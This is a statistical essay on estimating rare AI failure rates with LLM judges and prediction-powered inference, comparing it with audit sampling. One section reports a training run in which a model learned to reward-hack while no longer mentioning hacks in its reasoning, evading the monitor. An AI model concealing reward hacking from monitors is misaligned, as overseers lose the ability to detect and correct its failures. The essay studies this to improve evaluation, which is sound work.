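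They then replaced the judge's yes-or-no grades with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the tested model's answer. This raised every multiplier, but only those for Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 7B passed 2, and Llama 3 70B's did so only slightly. They also split MMLU into its 57 subjects. The multiplier exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude graded GPT-4, in one when Llama 3.1 405B graded GPT-4, and in none when GPT-4 graded either of those two stronger models.

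All these models are now old. Current judges are more accurate, but the models they have to grade have improved too. The experiments were also much easier for the judge than a failure rate of one in a thousand would be. GPT-4 answered 84% of the MMLU questions correctly, so if it graded a model that answered 99.9% correctly, it would flag about 16% of that model's correct answers.

### How often judges catch real failures

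Several recent safety studies checked their judges against human labels. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested assistants with and without a memory of earlier interactions, and compared a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge with human labels on 855 responses from each condition. *SARSteer* (2025), which tries to improve the safety of models that process audio, had annotators label 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts label 270 responses.

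The last of these gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 responses, so the judge missed 26 failures and raised 10 false alarms. Its stated precision implies that about 195 responses were failures, which means its recall was about 87% and it wrongly flagged about 13% of the other responses.

The last column below shows how much each judge would help if it had the same recall and false alarm rate on a model that fails 0.1% of the time. The values assume unlimited judge labels and a known best λ.

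| Judge tested in | Recall | False alarm rate | PPI++ multiplier at θ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More*, without memory | 95% (79 of 83) | 4.5% (35 of 772) | 1.019 |
| *Remembering More*, with memory | 99% (175 of 177) | 17% (112 of 678) | 1.005 |
| *SARSteer* | 98% (183 of 186) | 14% (43 of 314) | 1.006 |
| *Safe in the Future* | about 87% | about 13% | 1.005 |
| Running example | 60% | 1% | 1.034 |

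All four measured judges have much better recall than the one in the running example, but each would improve the estimate's precision by less. With the best of them, 1,000 human labels would give the same precision as 1,019 human labels alone.

The false alarm rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. Safety tests are full of prompts on dangerous topics, and *SARSteer* found that its judge flagged harmless responses because of their topic. A judge used mostly on recipes and spreadsheet questions should raise fewer false alarms. But the false alarm rate of the judge with 95% recall would have to fall from 4.5% to about 2.6% to match even the running example, and to below 0.1% to exceed the limit of two.

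Two of the studies point out that a judge with these errors overstates the failure rate, so its flag rate can serve as an upper bound. This bound is reasonable when a third of responses are unsafe, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge with 95% recall would flag 4.6% of outputs, 46 times the true rate.

Recall can also be much lower when failures are harder to recognise. For *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 risky questions and statements in Chinese and disguised them with 21 methods to make 8,877 more. Four language models answered all of them, and seven automated safety judges graded the answers. On the disguised prompts, the best judge caught 63.5% of the unsafe answers, close to the 60% in the running example. Several models together produced the reference labels, and three experts audited samples of them. If all those models overlooked an unsafe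 answer, it could have been labelled safe, and the true recall would then be lower.

Small samples of human labels give poor estimates of a judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a certification test built around those rates and works through four samples of 25 labels each. In all four, the same judge, a small Llama model, checks the same hate speech classifier. The judge's estimated recall is 100% in three samples and 83% in the other, and its estimated false alarm rate ranges from 0 to 53%. Feng and colleagues picked these samples to show their test and a human-only test disagreeing, so the samples are probably more extreme than usual. But each also contained between 3 and 12 failures for estimating recall, because the classifier was wrong 41% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.1%, more than 97% of samples this size would contain no failures.

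### Blind spots in common

A judge's recall on a collection of known failures may not carry over to the failures of a particular model. If the judge and the model learned from similar data, they may be wrong about the same things, and the judge will then miss the failures the model tends to produce.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that judges share weaknesses. Two of their disguises were acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines or phrases spell out a message. Both reduced the recall of all seven judges. This makes it more likely that the judges missed the same answers, though it doesn't prove it.

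In the MMLU experiment, the judge passes a wrong answer only if it would have chosen the same wrong answer itself, so every failure it misses is an error it shares with the model it grades.

Dorner and colleagues also work out an extreme case on yes-or-no questions, in which the judge gets wrong every question the tested model gets wrong, plus some others. The judge therefore passes every failure, and all its flags are false alarms. The multiplier can't exceed 1.125, and it reaches that only when the model fails a quarter of the time and the judge half the time. For a model that fails 0.1% of the time and a judge with a 1% false alarm rate, it is 1.00001. If several models fit this case, the judge also ranks them in reverse order of accuracy, because each extra correct answer is one more disagreement with the judge. Real models don't share errors this completely, but Dorner and colleagues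 cite earlier work on classifiers which found that better ones mostly get right what worse ones get right.

### Filtering and training against the judge

Developers can also create a blind spot by using the judge to improve the model. The simplest way is to block every output the judge flags. If a model fails 1% of the time and the judge has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, the judge is useful before filtering, with a PPI++ multiplier of 1.73. Out of a million outputs, 10,000 are failures. The filter blocks 9,000 of them and lets 1,000 through, so about 0.1% of the outputs that reach users are failures.

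The filter has cut the system's failures by a factor of ten. But if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same output, it will pass all 1,000 remaining failures again. Its recall and flag rate on the filtered system are then both zero, and its multiplier is 1. A developer who relied on the 90% recall from the earlier validation and saw that the judge no longer raised false alarms would expect a multiplier of 10.

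Some judges give different verdicts when asked twice, which weakens the effect. Suppose a judge always catches 85% of failures, never catches 5%, and catches the other 10% half the time. Its recall is 90%. After one round of filtering, half of the remaining failures are ones it never catches and half are ones it catches half the time, so its recall on a second pass is 25%.

Training against a judge can do more damage than filtering with one, because a filter only removes outputs, while training changes what the model produces. If the model loses reward for failures that the judge flags, it can avoid the loss equally well by learning to stop failing or by learning to fail in ways that the judge passes.

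Google saw something like the second outcome. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

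A judge that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning and no others would have had 89% recall at the start and 64% at the end. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the telltale features, the number of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone tracking the hacking vocabulary would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

This was one small run, separate from any production model, and Google inferred the hacks partly from indirect signs. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The penalty applied to the reasoning, not to a judge's verdicts about finished outputs, so the case is a close analogy for training against an output judge rather than an example of it.

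Losing the reasoning as evidence makes failures harder to catch. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a GPT-4o monitor was much better at catching reward hacking in coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Google cites an accident of its own as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Selection can also happen without any filter or training. A developer who compares ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags favours both versions that fail less and versions whose failures the judge misses. The effect should be milder, since ten versions offer much less to choose from than thousands of training steps.

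### Judges that played no part in selection

None of this applies to a judge used only for measurement. If nobody has used its verdicts to filter outputs, train the model or choose between versions, development hasn't selectively removed the failures it catches, which would lower its recall. A developer can therefore use one judge for filtering and another for estimating the failure rate, as long as the second judge's results don't influence development.

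The second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the filter's. Suppose it has 60% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and the filter has brought the failure rate down to 0.1%. If its misses are unrelated to the filter's, it still catches 60% of the remaining failures, and 1,000 human labels give the same precision as 1,034 would without the judge, as in the running example. If the two tend to miss the same failures and the second judge catches only 20% of those remaining, the equivalent number falls to 1,004. A judge that uses different evidence, such as one that runs the code instead of reading it, is more likely to keep its recall than another language model reading the same text.

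The filtering judge can still be somewhat useful for measurement if it gives a score instead of a verdict. The developer might block only outputs with high scores and use a lower threshold when measuring failures. The judge would then catch some of the failures that got past the filter, but it would also raise more false alarms.

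## A human sample that contains no missed failure

Suppose a judge has none of the problems described so far. Nobody has used it to filter outputs or train a model, it never raises a false alarm, and it still catches 60% of failures when the model fails 0.1% of the time. The sample multiplier is 2.5, and the PPI estimate is right on average. But the estimate's 95% normal interval contains the true failure rate only 33% of the time.

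### An interval that closes on the flag rate

Without false alarms, the rectifier is the number of missed failures in the human sample divided by 1,000. Each human-labelled output has a 0.0004 chance of being a missed failure, so the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − 0.0004)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 67%.

In such a sample, the human and the judge agree on every output. The rectifier is zero, and so is its estimated variance, because all thousand differences are identical. The only remaining uncertainty in the formula comes from estimating the flag rate, and it is tiny with a million judge labels. The 95% interval runs from 0.055% to 0.065%. The true rate of 0.1% is about 16 standard errors above the estimate.

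If the sample does contain a missed failure, the estimate jumps and the interval becomes very wide:

| Missed failures in the human sample | Probability | PPI estimate | Normal interval | Contains 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% | 0.06% | 0.055% to 0.065% | No |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.16% | −0.04% to 0.36% | Yes |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.26% | −0.02% to 0.54% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.36% | 0.02% to 0.70% | Yes |

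Samples with four or more misses are too rare to matter, so the coverage is about 33%. The normal interval from human labels alone has the same weakness, but it shrinks to zero width only when the sample contains no failures at all. That happens 37% of the time, so the interval covers the true rate 63% of the time. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval from the same labels covers the true rate 98% of the time, and the one-sided exact bound always covers it.

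The PPI estimate is better than the human-only one, with a mean squared error 40% as large, but its interval is worse. Failures that the judge catches drop out of the rectifier, which leaves fewer events for measuring the uncertainty. A better judge can therefore reduce coverage, which falls from 33% to 18% when recall rises from 60% to 80%. Coverage recovers only when recall is so close to 100% that the rate of missed failures is within the flag rate's margin of error.

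When the judge and the human labels agree on all 1,000 outputs, the rule of three shows only that missed failures make up less than about 0.3% of outputs, which is three times the model's whole failure rate. The developer could therefore mistake a judge that misses failures for an excellent one. The error is also dangerous because the interval lies entirely below the true failure rate, so the model looks more reliable than it is. The developer would need about 7,500 human labels to reduce the chance of a sample with no missed failures to 5%. Auditors face the same difficulty when a sample of accounts contains no errors.

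False alarms prevent the collapse. With f = 0.01, the human sample contains about ten of them, so the rectifier is practically never all zeros. The interval's coverage is about 92%, close to the nominal level, but its half-width is typically 0.63 percentage points. Around an estimate that happens to be exactly right, the interval runs from −0.53% to 0.73%, a width more than twelve times the failure rate. Even a one-sided version would have an upper limit of 0.63%, while the exact bound from the human labels alone is 0.47% after one failure, so the developer would do better without this judge.

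### PPI++ when the sample contains no failure

The PPI++ interval collapses in a different case, when the experts find no failures. The human labels are then all zero, so their covariance with the judge's flags is also zero. This makes the estimated λ zero, and PPI++ falls back on the human-only estimate, which is zero with zero estimated variance. The interval is therefore the single point 0%. This happens in 37% of samples, regardless of the judge. In nearly all other samples the interval contains the true rate, so coverage is about 63% for both judges in the running example, the same as for human labels alone.

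Estimating λ also adds error to the final estimate. Mani and colleagues calculate this added error exactly for a version of PPI++ that uses cross-fitting, which splits the human labels in two, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. Cross-fitting removes the bias of ordinary PPI++ because λ no longer depends on the labels it is applied to.

Write C for the covariance of Y and F, Ĉ for its estimate from half the labels, and p for the flag rate. With unlimited judge labels and yes-or-no verdicts, the theorem of Mani and colleagues becomes

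$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}-\underbrace{\frac{C^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}}_{\text{gain}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\hat C-C)^2]}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}}_{\text{loss}}+\underbrace{\frac{2C^2(1-2p)^2}{n^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)^2}}_{\text{cross-term}}$$

The first term is the human-only variance. The gain reduces this variance by a share ρ², and the loss arises because the covariance is unknown. The cross-term arises because each half of the labels is used once to set λ and once to estimate the failure rate, so the two results are dependent. If the expected squared error in the covariance estimate is larger than the squared covariance, cross-fitted PPI++ must be worse than using the human labels alone.

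The gain shrinks as 1/n, like the human-only variance, while the last two terms shrink as 1/n². A large-sample analysis drops those two terms, which is why PPI++ seemed never to do harm, but they are far from negligible when failures are rare. A second result in the paper gives the exact error in the covariance, which is roughly 2C/n for rare failures. The estimated covariance is essentially a count of caught failures, and a count of rare events has a variance about equal to its mean.

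In the running example, with 1,000 human labels, the terms have these sizes relative to the human-only variance:

| | f = 0.01 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | −3.3% | −60.0% |
| Loss | +11.2% | +199.6% |
| Cross-term | +0.6% | +199.6% |
| Variance of cross-fitted PPI++ | 108.5% | 439% |
| Human labels needed to break even | about 3,560 | about 6,650 |

The multiplier of 1.03 for the judge with false alarms applies to a developer who knows the best λ. When λ is estimated, the multiplier falls to 0.92, so 1,000 human labels combined with a million judge labels are worth 922 human labels alone.

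The judge without false alarms does far more damage at this sample size, even though it is a much better judge. Its flags are so rare that a single one changes λ greatly. Each half of the human sample contains 0.3 caught failures on average. λ is zero if a half contains none and about 3.3 if it contains one, when the best value is 1. A judge whose verdicts were unrelated to the truth would do less harm, since Mani and colleagues show that it would multiply the variance by only 1 + 2/(n−2), an increase of 0.2% for 1,000 labels.

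When failures and flags are both rare, the break-even condition simplifies to

$$n>\frac{2}{\theta r}+\frac{2}{p}$$

The human sample must contain about two caught failures on average if most flags are false alarms, and about four if none are. In the running example, it contains an average of 0.6.

The paper also offers its bell-curve threshold as a rule of thumb, which for cross-fitted PPI++ is a correlation of 1/√(n/2 − 2). By that rule, 65 human labels would be enough for the judge with false alarms and 8 for the judge without them. The exact formula requires more than 50 times as many for the first judge and more than 800 times as many for the second, so the rule of thumb is not useful for rare failures. A developer can instead apply the exact formula before paying for any labels, by guessing the failure rate, the recall and the false alarm rate.

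Cross-fitting doesn't prevent the interval from collapsing. In a sample without failures, both halves give a λ of zero, and the interval is again a single point at 0%.

### A variance estimate that is too optimistic

The interval depends on an estimated variance, and for ordinary PPI++ that estimate can be misleading even when the sample contains failures. The usual approach treats λ as if it had been fixed in advance. With unlimited judge labels, this gives

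$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(Y)-\frac{\hat C^2}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}\right]$$

with Ĉ now coming from all the human labels. The formula subtracts a square from the human-only estimate, which is why the PPI++ interval is never the wider of the two. Even if the judge's flags are unrelated to real failures, any chance covariance in the sample narrows the interval, whether it is positive or negative.

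When failures are rare, the formula can give a negative variance. Suppose the judge never raises a false alarm and the human sample contains one failure, which the judge catches. The sample variance of the human labels is 0.001 and the estimated covariance is also about 0.001, but the variance of the flags, known from the million judge labels, is 0.0006. The bracket is then 0.001 − 0.001²/0.0006, which is negative, so the standard error can't be calculated. In the running example with f = 0, this happens in about a third of all samples.

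A second common method measures how much Y − λF varies across the human-labelled outputs, so its result can't be negative. Mani and colleagues show that this result is also below the human-only estimate, as long as the flags vary at most twice as much in the human sample as overall. That condition holds when the sample contains one caught failure but not when it contains two.

Mani and colleagues tested the consequences on protein data in which each label records whether part of a protein is disordered, meaning it lacks a fixed structure. The predictions came from AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, and had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. The experiment drew 50,000 small samples, treated the remaining data as unlabelled and took the average over the whole set as the truth. With 20 labels, the ordinary PPI++ interval contained the truth 87% of the time. The cross-fitted and human-only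 intervals both contained it more often. When noise was added to reduce the correlation to 0.48, cross-fitting matched the coverage of human labels alone, while ordinary PPI++ still had lower coverage. A set of galaxy images gave similar results.

The results for estimation error were more favourable. On the protein data, cross-fitted PPI++ had lower error than the human-only estimate from about 20 labels upwards. Ordinary PPI++ did so from about 10, although its intervals were too narrow. But disordered regions are common in these data. If they occurred in only one case in a thousand, 98% of samples of 20 would contain none.

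Using the same labels twice can do more harm when one of those uses is training the predictor. In simulations by Lee and Kim with a continuous outcome, PPI intervals covered the truth only about 58% of the time when a tenth of the data had labels and the predictor was trained on those same labels. Fitting the predictor on separate folds raised coverage to slightly below the nominal 95%. Separate folds correct how the method uses the information in the labels, but they can't supply information about failures when the sample contains none.

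### Simulations and real data at low rates

Most tests of PPI don't cover rates this low. Chen, Lu and colleagues found close to nominal coverage for PPI and PPI++, but the lowest rate in their simulations was 10%. At that rate, even their smallest human samples, with 20 labels, would contain two positives on average, compared with one in the running example's 1,000 labels.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, used a dataset much closer to the running example, with 142,404 card payments, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. They simulated 1,000 labelling rounds, each labelling about 2.5% of the payments. The intervals from PPI and from plain random sampling each contained the true fraud rate in 92.1% of rounds.

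This is far better than 33%, mainly because those samples were larger. About 3,560 labels contain 5.6 frauds on average, and the calculation used above for human-only intervals gives about 91% coverage for that number. Another reason is that the predictions in this experiment were probabilities, so the differences between labels and predictions were never all exactly zero. With a yes-or-no judge that caught 60% of frauds and raised no false alarms, 11% of samples this size would contain no missed fraud, and the interval would collapse in each of them.

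Wu and colleagues also tested three methods that choose which payments to label, favouring those the model is unsure about. Their coverage was 64.6%, 82.0% and 63.4%. Wu and colleagues hypothesise a cause similar to the one in the running example. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these methods seldom picked them. A sample with none of them gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small. Wu and colleagues left this dataset out of their efficiency comparisons because a narrow interval is useless without adequate coverage. That seems right, and the same applies to a multiplier of 2.5 with 33% coverage.

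A real survey has produced a sample with no missed cases. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson, 2025) estimates how many of the roughly 1.46 million police reports filed in Sweden in 2022 described hate crimes. Only about 0.4% of reports do. A classifier divided the reports into likely hate crimes and the rest, and one author read 100 from each group. Of the 100 likely hate crimes, 60 were hate crimes, and none of the other 100 were.

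Scaling up each group separately gave a total of 4,618 with a standard error of 263. The second group holds more than 99% of all reports, but it added nothing to either figure because none of the 100 reports sampled from it was a hate crime. A normal interval would end at about 5,130. But the exact upper bound on the share of hate crimes in that group is 3%, or about 43,000 reports. Waldetoft and colleagues recognise that their standard error is probably too low. They also saw the problem in 10,000 simulated samples from a similar collection with known labels, where the estimates fell into two clusters, one for samples with no missed case and a much higher one for samples with at least one.

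### Bootstrap and Wilson intervals

The normal interval is unsuitable for rare events, and better small-sample intervals have existed for a century. But some of the alternatives fail in the same way, and those that work lose most of the benefit of using the judge.

The bootstrap fails when the original sample contains no missed failure. It draws many new samples from the original, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. None of these resamples can contain a missed failure either, so the rectifier is zero every time. A bootstrap interval based on percentiles therefore has the same 33% coverage in the running example. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for small AI evaluations in general. The accompanying software also uses the bootstrap to steady the estimate of λ, by pulling it towards a target that comes from the labelled data. When those data contain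 no failures, every resample gives a λ of zero, and there is nothing to pull the estimate towards. The software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 human labels, but a sample of 1,000 passes that check even if it contains no failures.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding pseudo-counts, a few invented observations, before resampling. This stops the collapse, but the invented observations then determine the answer. Suppose the human sample contains no misses and the developer adds pseudo-counts to the rectifier before calculating a normal interval. The upper limit for the failure rate is 0.36% with one invented miss and one invented agreement, and 0.54% with two of each.

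Chen, Lu and colleagues used another adjustment, which calculates the interval in log-odds and converts it back. This keeps both limits between 0 and 1, but it can't be used when the estimate is negative, as many plain PPI estimates are with f = 0.01. With f = 0 and no misses in the human sample, the method can be used but barely changes the interval, because the estimated variance is still almost zero.

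The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, does better. The normal interval calculates the standard error as if the estimate were the truth. Wilson's method goes through all possible rates, calculates the standard error that each would imply, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the estimate. If the human sample contains no misses, a miss rate q stays in the interval as long as

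$$q\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q\le\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}$$

For n = 1,000 the limit is 0.38%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a Wilson interval is not centred on the sample average, which helps to keep it from shrinking to zero width. When failures are rare, the expected number of misses is a better guide to whether a normal interval is suitable than the number of datapoints. The running example has only 0.4 expected misses, yet its 1,000 datapoints put it above the threshold in that paper's full title, which advises against normal intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) confirms that the Wilson interval stays between 0 and 1 for every sample, including those with no successes or all successes.

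To use the Wilson interval with PPI, the developer can calculate it for the miss rate and add the flag rate of 0.06%. If the sample contains no misses, the resulting interval for the failure rate runs from 0.06% to 0.44% and contains the true rate. Over all samples, the interval contains the true rate about 94% of the time. It fails only in samples with two or more misses, where it lies too high, so its upper limit is never too low. A developer who couldn't rule out false alarms would have to set the lower limit to zero, but the upper limit would stay the same. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) also finds that Wilson intervals come close to their nominal coverage on average, though only the Clopper–Pearson interval is suitable when a conservative interval is essential.

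The drawback is a high upper limit, which averages 0.51% over repeated samples for PPI with a Wilson interval, compared with 0.56% for a Wilson interval from the human labels alone. A million labels from a judge that never raises a false alarm lower the limit by only about 8%, although the multiplier of 2.5 suggested the precision of 2,500 human labels. The limit stays high because 1,000 human labels can't rule out a miss rate of 0.38%, and the judge's labels provide no information about the failures it misses. PPI++ gives no improvement in a sample without failures, because its λ is zero and the Wilson interval has the same upper limit of 0.38% with or without the judge.

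Waldetoft and colleagues addressed the problem differently, by replacing the classifier's yes-or-no labels with its probabilities in the group of unlikely reports. The estimated total rose from 4,618 to 6,193, and the standard error rose from 263 to 1,220. A third method, which selected reports for reading in proportion to those probabilities, gave 6,051 with a standard error of 548, so 6,193 is probably closer to the truth than 4,618.

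The larger standard error measures how much the classifier's probabilities vary among the hundred reports from that group. It still doesn't measure missed hate crimes, because those reports contained none. The variation in probabilities is a reasonable substitute if most missed hate crimes have probabilities well above zero. But if the classifier is confidently wrong about them, as the fraud model was about 39 of its 223 frauds, a sample that contains none of them will again give an interval that is too narrow.

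## Financial audits with rare errors

Auditors encountered this problem in the 1960s, using the same estimator. A company's books contain thousands of recorded amounts, most of them correct, and an auditor can check perhaps a hundred. If none of the hundred is wrong, the confidence interval for the total error, based on the normal approximation, contains only zero. Studies of real accounts have since shown how often such intervals miss the true error and why.

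### The difference estimator

Take a company whose customers owe it money on 10,000 accounts. The recorded amounts, or book values, add up to $10 million. An auditor picks 100 accounts at random, works out what each customer really owes (the audited value) and finds one account overstated by $400. That is an average of $4 per sampled account, so the auditor subtracts $40,000 from the book total and estimates that customers owe $9.96 million. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. With B for book values and A for audited values, the estimate per account is

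$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}B_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-B_i)$$

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that this is the PPI formula for an average. The parts correspond as follows:

| Audit | Evaluation with a judge |
|---|---|
| Account | Model output |
| Book value | Judge label |
| Audited value | Human label |
| Average of audited minus book value | Rectifier |
| Difference estimator | PPI |
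| Generalized regression estimator | PPI++ |

In the last row, the weight λ is the slope of a regression of the true values on the predictions. Mozer traces both estimators to survey research of the 1970s and argues that PPI's main guarantee, that it remains valid however poor the predictions are, is the defining property of this older family. PPI's additions include methods for regression coefficients and quantiles, which don't help in estimating a failure rate.

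Auditors mostly worry about overstatement, meaning that a company owns less than its books record. A failure that the judge misses is also an overstatement if each output the judge passes is recorded as one dollar of acceptable output. The expert finds that the output is worth nothing, so the books are overstated by the full dollar.

### Samples without errors

Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, described the difficulty to the American Statistical Association in 1963. A panel of the US National Research Council recounts the history in its 1988 report, *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*.

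The simplest estimate ignores the book values. The auditor averages the 100 audited amounts and multiplies by the number of accounts, which corresponds to using human labels alone. If the sampled accounts happen to be larger than average, the estimate exceeds the book total even when every sampled account is correct. Stringer objected that, for an auditor, "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations". The difference estimator satisfies this requirement because it equals the book total whenever the sample contains no errors. But its estimated standard error is then zero, which implies that the total is known exactly even though 9,900 accounts have not been checked.

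Neter and Loebbecke measured the consequences in *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations* (1975). They took four sets of real accounts, made versions of each with error rates from 0.5% to 30%, and drew 600 random samples of 100 accounts from each version. For every sample they calculated a normal interval of two standard errors on each side, which should contain the true total 95.4% of the time. Swinamer (1996), in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, describes the accounts and reprints the coverage of the difference estimator:

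| Accounts | Direction of errors | 0.5% wrong | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company, money owed by customers | Both | 30.5% | 37.3% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Medium-size manufacturer, inventory | Both | 31.2% | 41.8% | 82.3% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| Medium-size manufacturer, money owed by customers | Overstated only | 23.3% | 36.8% | 73.7% | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| Large manufacturer, money owed by customers | Overstated only | 21.2% | 30.0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 74.8% |

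At an error rate of 0.5%, about 61% of samples of 100 contain no error, and the interval fails in all of them, so coverage can't exceed about 39%. The measured coverage was lower because an interval can also fail when the sample contains only a small error. In the example above, the single $400 error gives an upper limit of about $118,000 for the total overstatement. If three other accounts are each overstated by $50,000, that limit is too low. In a 1973 article quoted by Swinamer, Anderson and Teitlebaum objected that treating two or three small errors as typical assumes there are no large ones, which is what the auditor is supposed to establish.

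At an error rate of 5%, fewer than 1% of samples contain no errors. Coverage was still only 74% and 58% for the two sets of accounts in which every error was an overstatement.

The estimates themselves were very accurate. For the large manufacturer at a 0.5% error rate, the difference estimator's typical error was 1.1% of the true total, compared with 20% for the estimate from audited amounts alone. This is a sample multiplier of more than 300, but the difference estimator's interval covered the true total only 21% of the time. For the medium-size manufacturer's customer accounts, the multiplier was above 50,000 and the coverage was 23%. Intervals from audited amounts alone had coverage between 82% and 94%.

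Neter and Loebbecke also tried a weighted average of the two estimates, with a weight of 0.1 on the audited amounts alone, which is the same as PPI++ with λ fixed at 0.9. At the 0.5% error rate, coverage rose to between 82% and 94%, and the typical error was still about a tenth of that from audited amounts alone. The remedy relies on accounts being of different sizes, because a tenth of that variation stays in the standard error even if no sampled account is wrong. But if a human sample contains no failures and the judge raises no false alarms, all the labels are zero and the standard error is almost zero for any λ. Even for accounts, the remedy wasn't reliable, with coverage of 79% for the large manufacturer at a 30% error rate.

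Other researchers tested regression estimators, the counterpart of PPI++ with an estimated λ, on the same four sets of accounts. *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, part of the same National Research Council report, summarises two of these studies. Baker and Copeland (1979) found that at low error rates the regression estimator's coverage was even worse than the difference estimator's. Beck (1980) obtained results similar to Neter and Loebbecke's.

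### Why the upper limit fails

Kaplan had suggested a cause in 1973. Most errors in accounts are exactly zero, and the few others vary in size. A normal confidence interval assumes that the estimate's error, divided by its estimated standard error, roughly follows a bell curve. Kaplan observed that this assumption may fail when the data mix many zeros with a few nonzero errors.

Frost and Tamura extended this work in 1986 and 1987, and traced the failure to skewness, or lopsidedness. Suppose all errors are overstatements. A sample with too few of them underestimates the total error. It also gives too small a standard error, because the spread in the sample comes from the errors it contains, so the upper limit is much too low. A sample with too many errors overestimates the total error, but its standard error is also large, so the interval usually still includes the true total.

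Frost and Tamura estimated how often each end of a 95% interval fails when the sizes of the overstatements follow an exponential distribution, with many small errors and a few large ones. Each end should fail 2.5% of the time. These are their results for an error rate of 1%:

| Sample size | Expected errors in sample | Upper limit too low | Lower limit too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 65.0% | 0.0% |
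| 100 | 1 | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| 200 | 2 | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| 400 | 4 | 21.9% | 0.1% |
| 800 | 8 | 14.4% | 0.2% |

The sample size matters almost entirely because it changes the expected number of errors. With 100 accounts and an 8% error rate, which also gives eight expected errors, the upper limit is too low 14.5% of the time. With 128 expected errors, it is still too low 4.5% of the time.

The formula for skewness explains this. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a bell curve. If a small share q of items contain errors, the skewness of the average over n items is approximately

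$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}}\ \text{(errors of equal size)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{6}{2^{3/2}\sqrt{nq}}\approx\frac{2.1}{\sqrt{nq}}\ \text{(exponential sizes)}$$

The expected number of errors is nq. Missed failures are easier to handle than accounting errors because they all have the same size. With four expected errors, the upper limit is too low about 9% of the time if the errors are equal in size and 22% if their sizes are exponentially distributed. But the running example has only 0.4 expected missed failures in its 1,000 human labels, and it would take 20,000 labels to raise that number to eight.

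Missed failures are also all errors of the same sign, so when the PPI interval for a judge without false alarms misses the true failure rate, it nearly always lies too low. False alarms have the opposite sign, and with f = 0.01 they outnumber missed failures by 25 to 1 and reverse the skewness. The interval then lies entirely above the true failure rate in about 7% of samples and entirely below it in about 1%, so its upper limit is fairly safe.

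Tax and benefit agencies have the opposite problem, because they often claim back only the lower limit of an estimated overpayment. In *The Bootstrap*, Kvanli and Schauer simulated accounts in which 2% of items were wrong. The lower limit should have exceeded the true total in 5% of samples but did so in less than 1%, so agencies would claim less than the evidence justified. A refined bootstrap raised the rate to between 3% and 4%. As with missed failures, the bootstrap can't help when the sample contains no errors.

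Some agencies also extrapolate from a sample only if it contains a minimum number of errors. The US Department of Health and Human Services requires six. An agency can drop a claim when there are fewer, but a developer who finds few failures still needs an upper limit on the failure rate. Only about one in 1,700 of the running example's human samples would contain six failures.

### The Stringer bound

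Working with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University, Stringer developed a replacement for the normal interval. The auditor first samples individual dollars instead of accounts, so a $5,000 account is five times as likely to enter the sample as a $1,000 account. For each sampled dollar, the auditor checks the whole account that contains it and records the taint, the error as a share of the account's book value. A $1,000 account overstated by $400 has a taint of 0.4, and an account that should be zero has a taint of 1. The method assumes that no account is understated and that none is overstated by more than its book value.

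Let U_j be the exact binomial bound after j errors in a sample of n dollars, and arrange the m taints from largest to smallest, t₁ to t_m. The upper limit for the share of the book total that is overstated is

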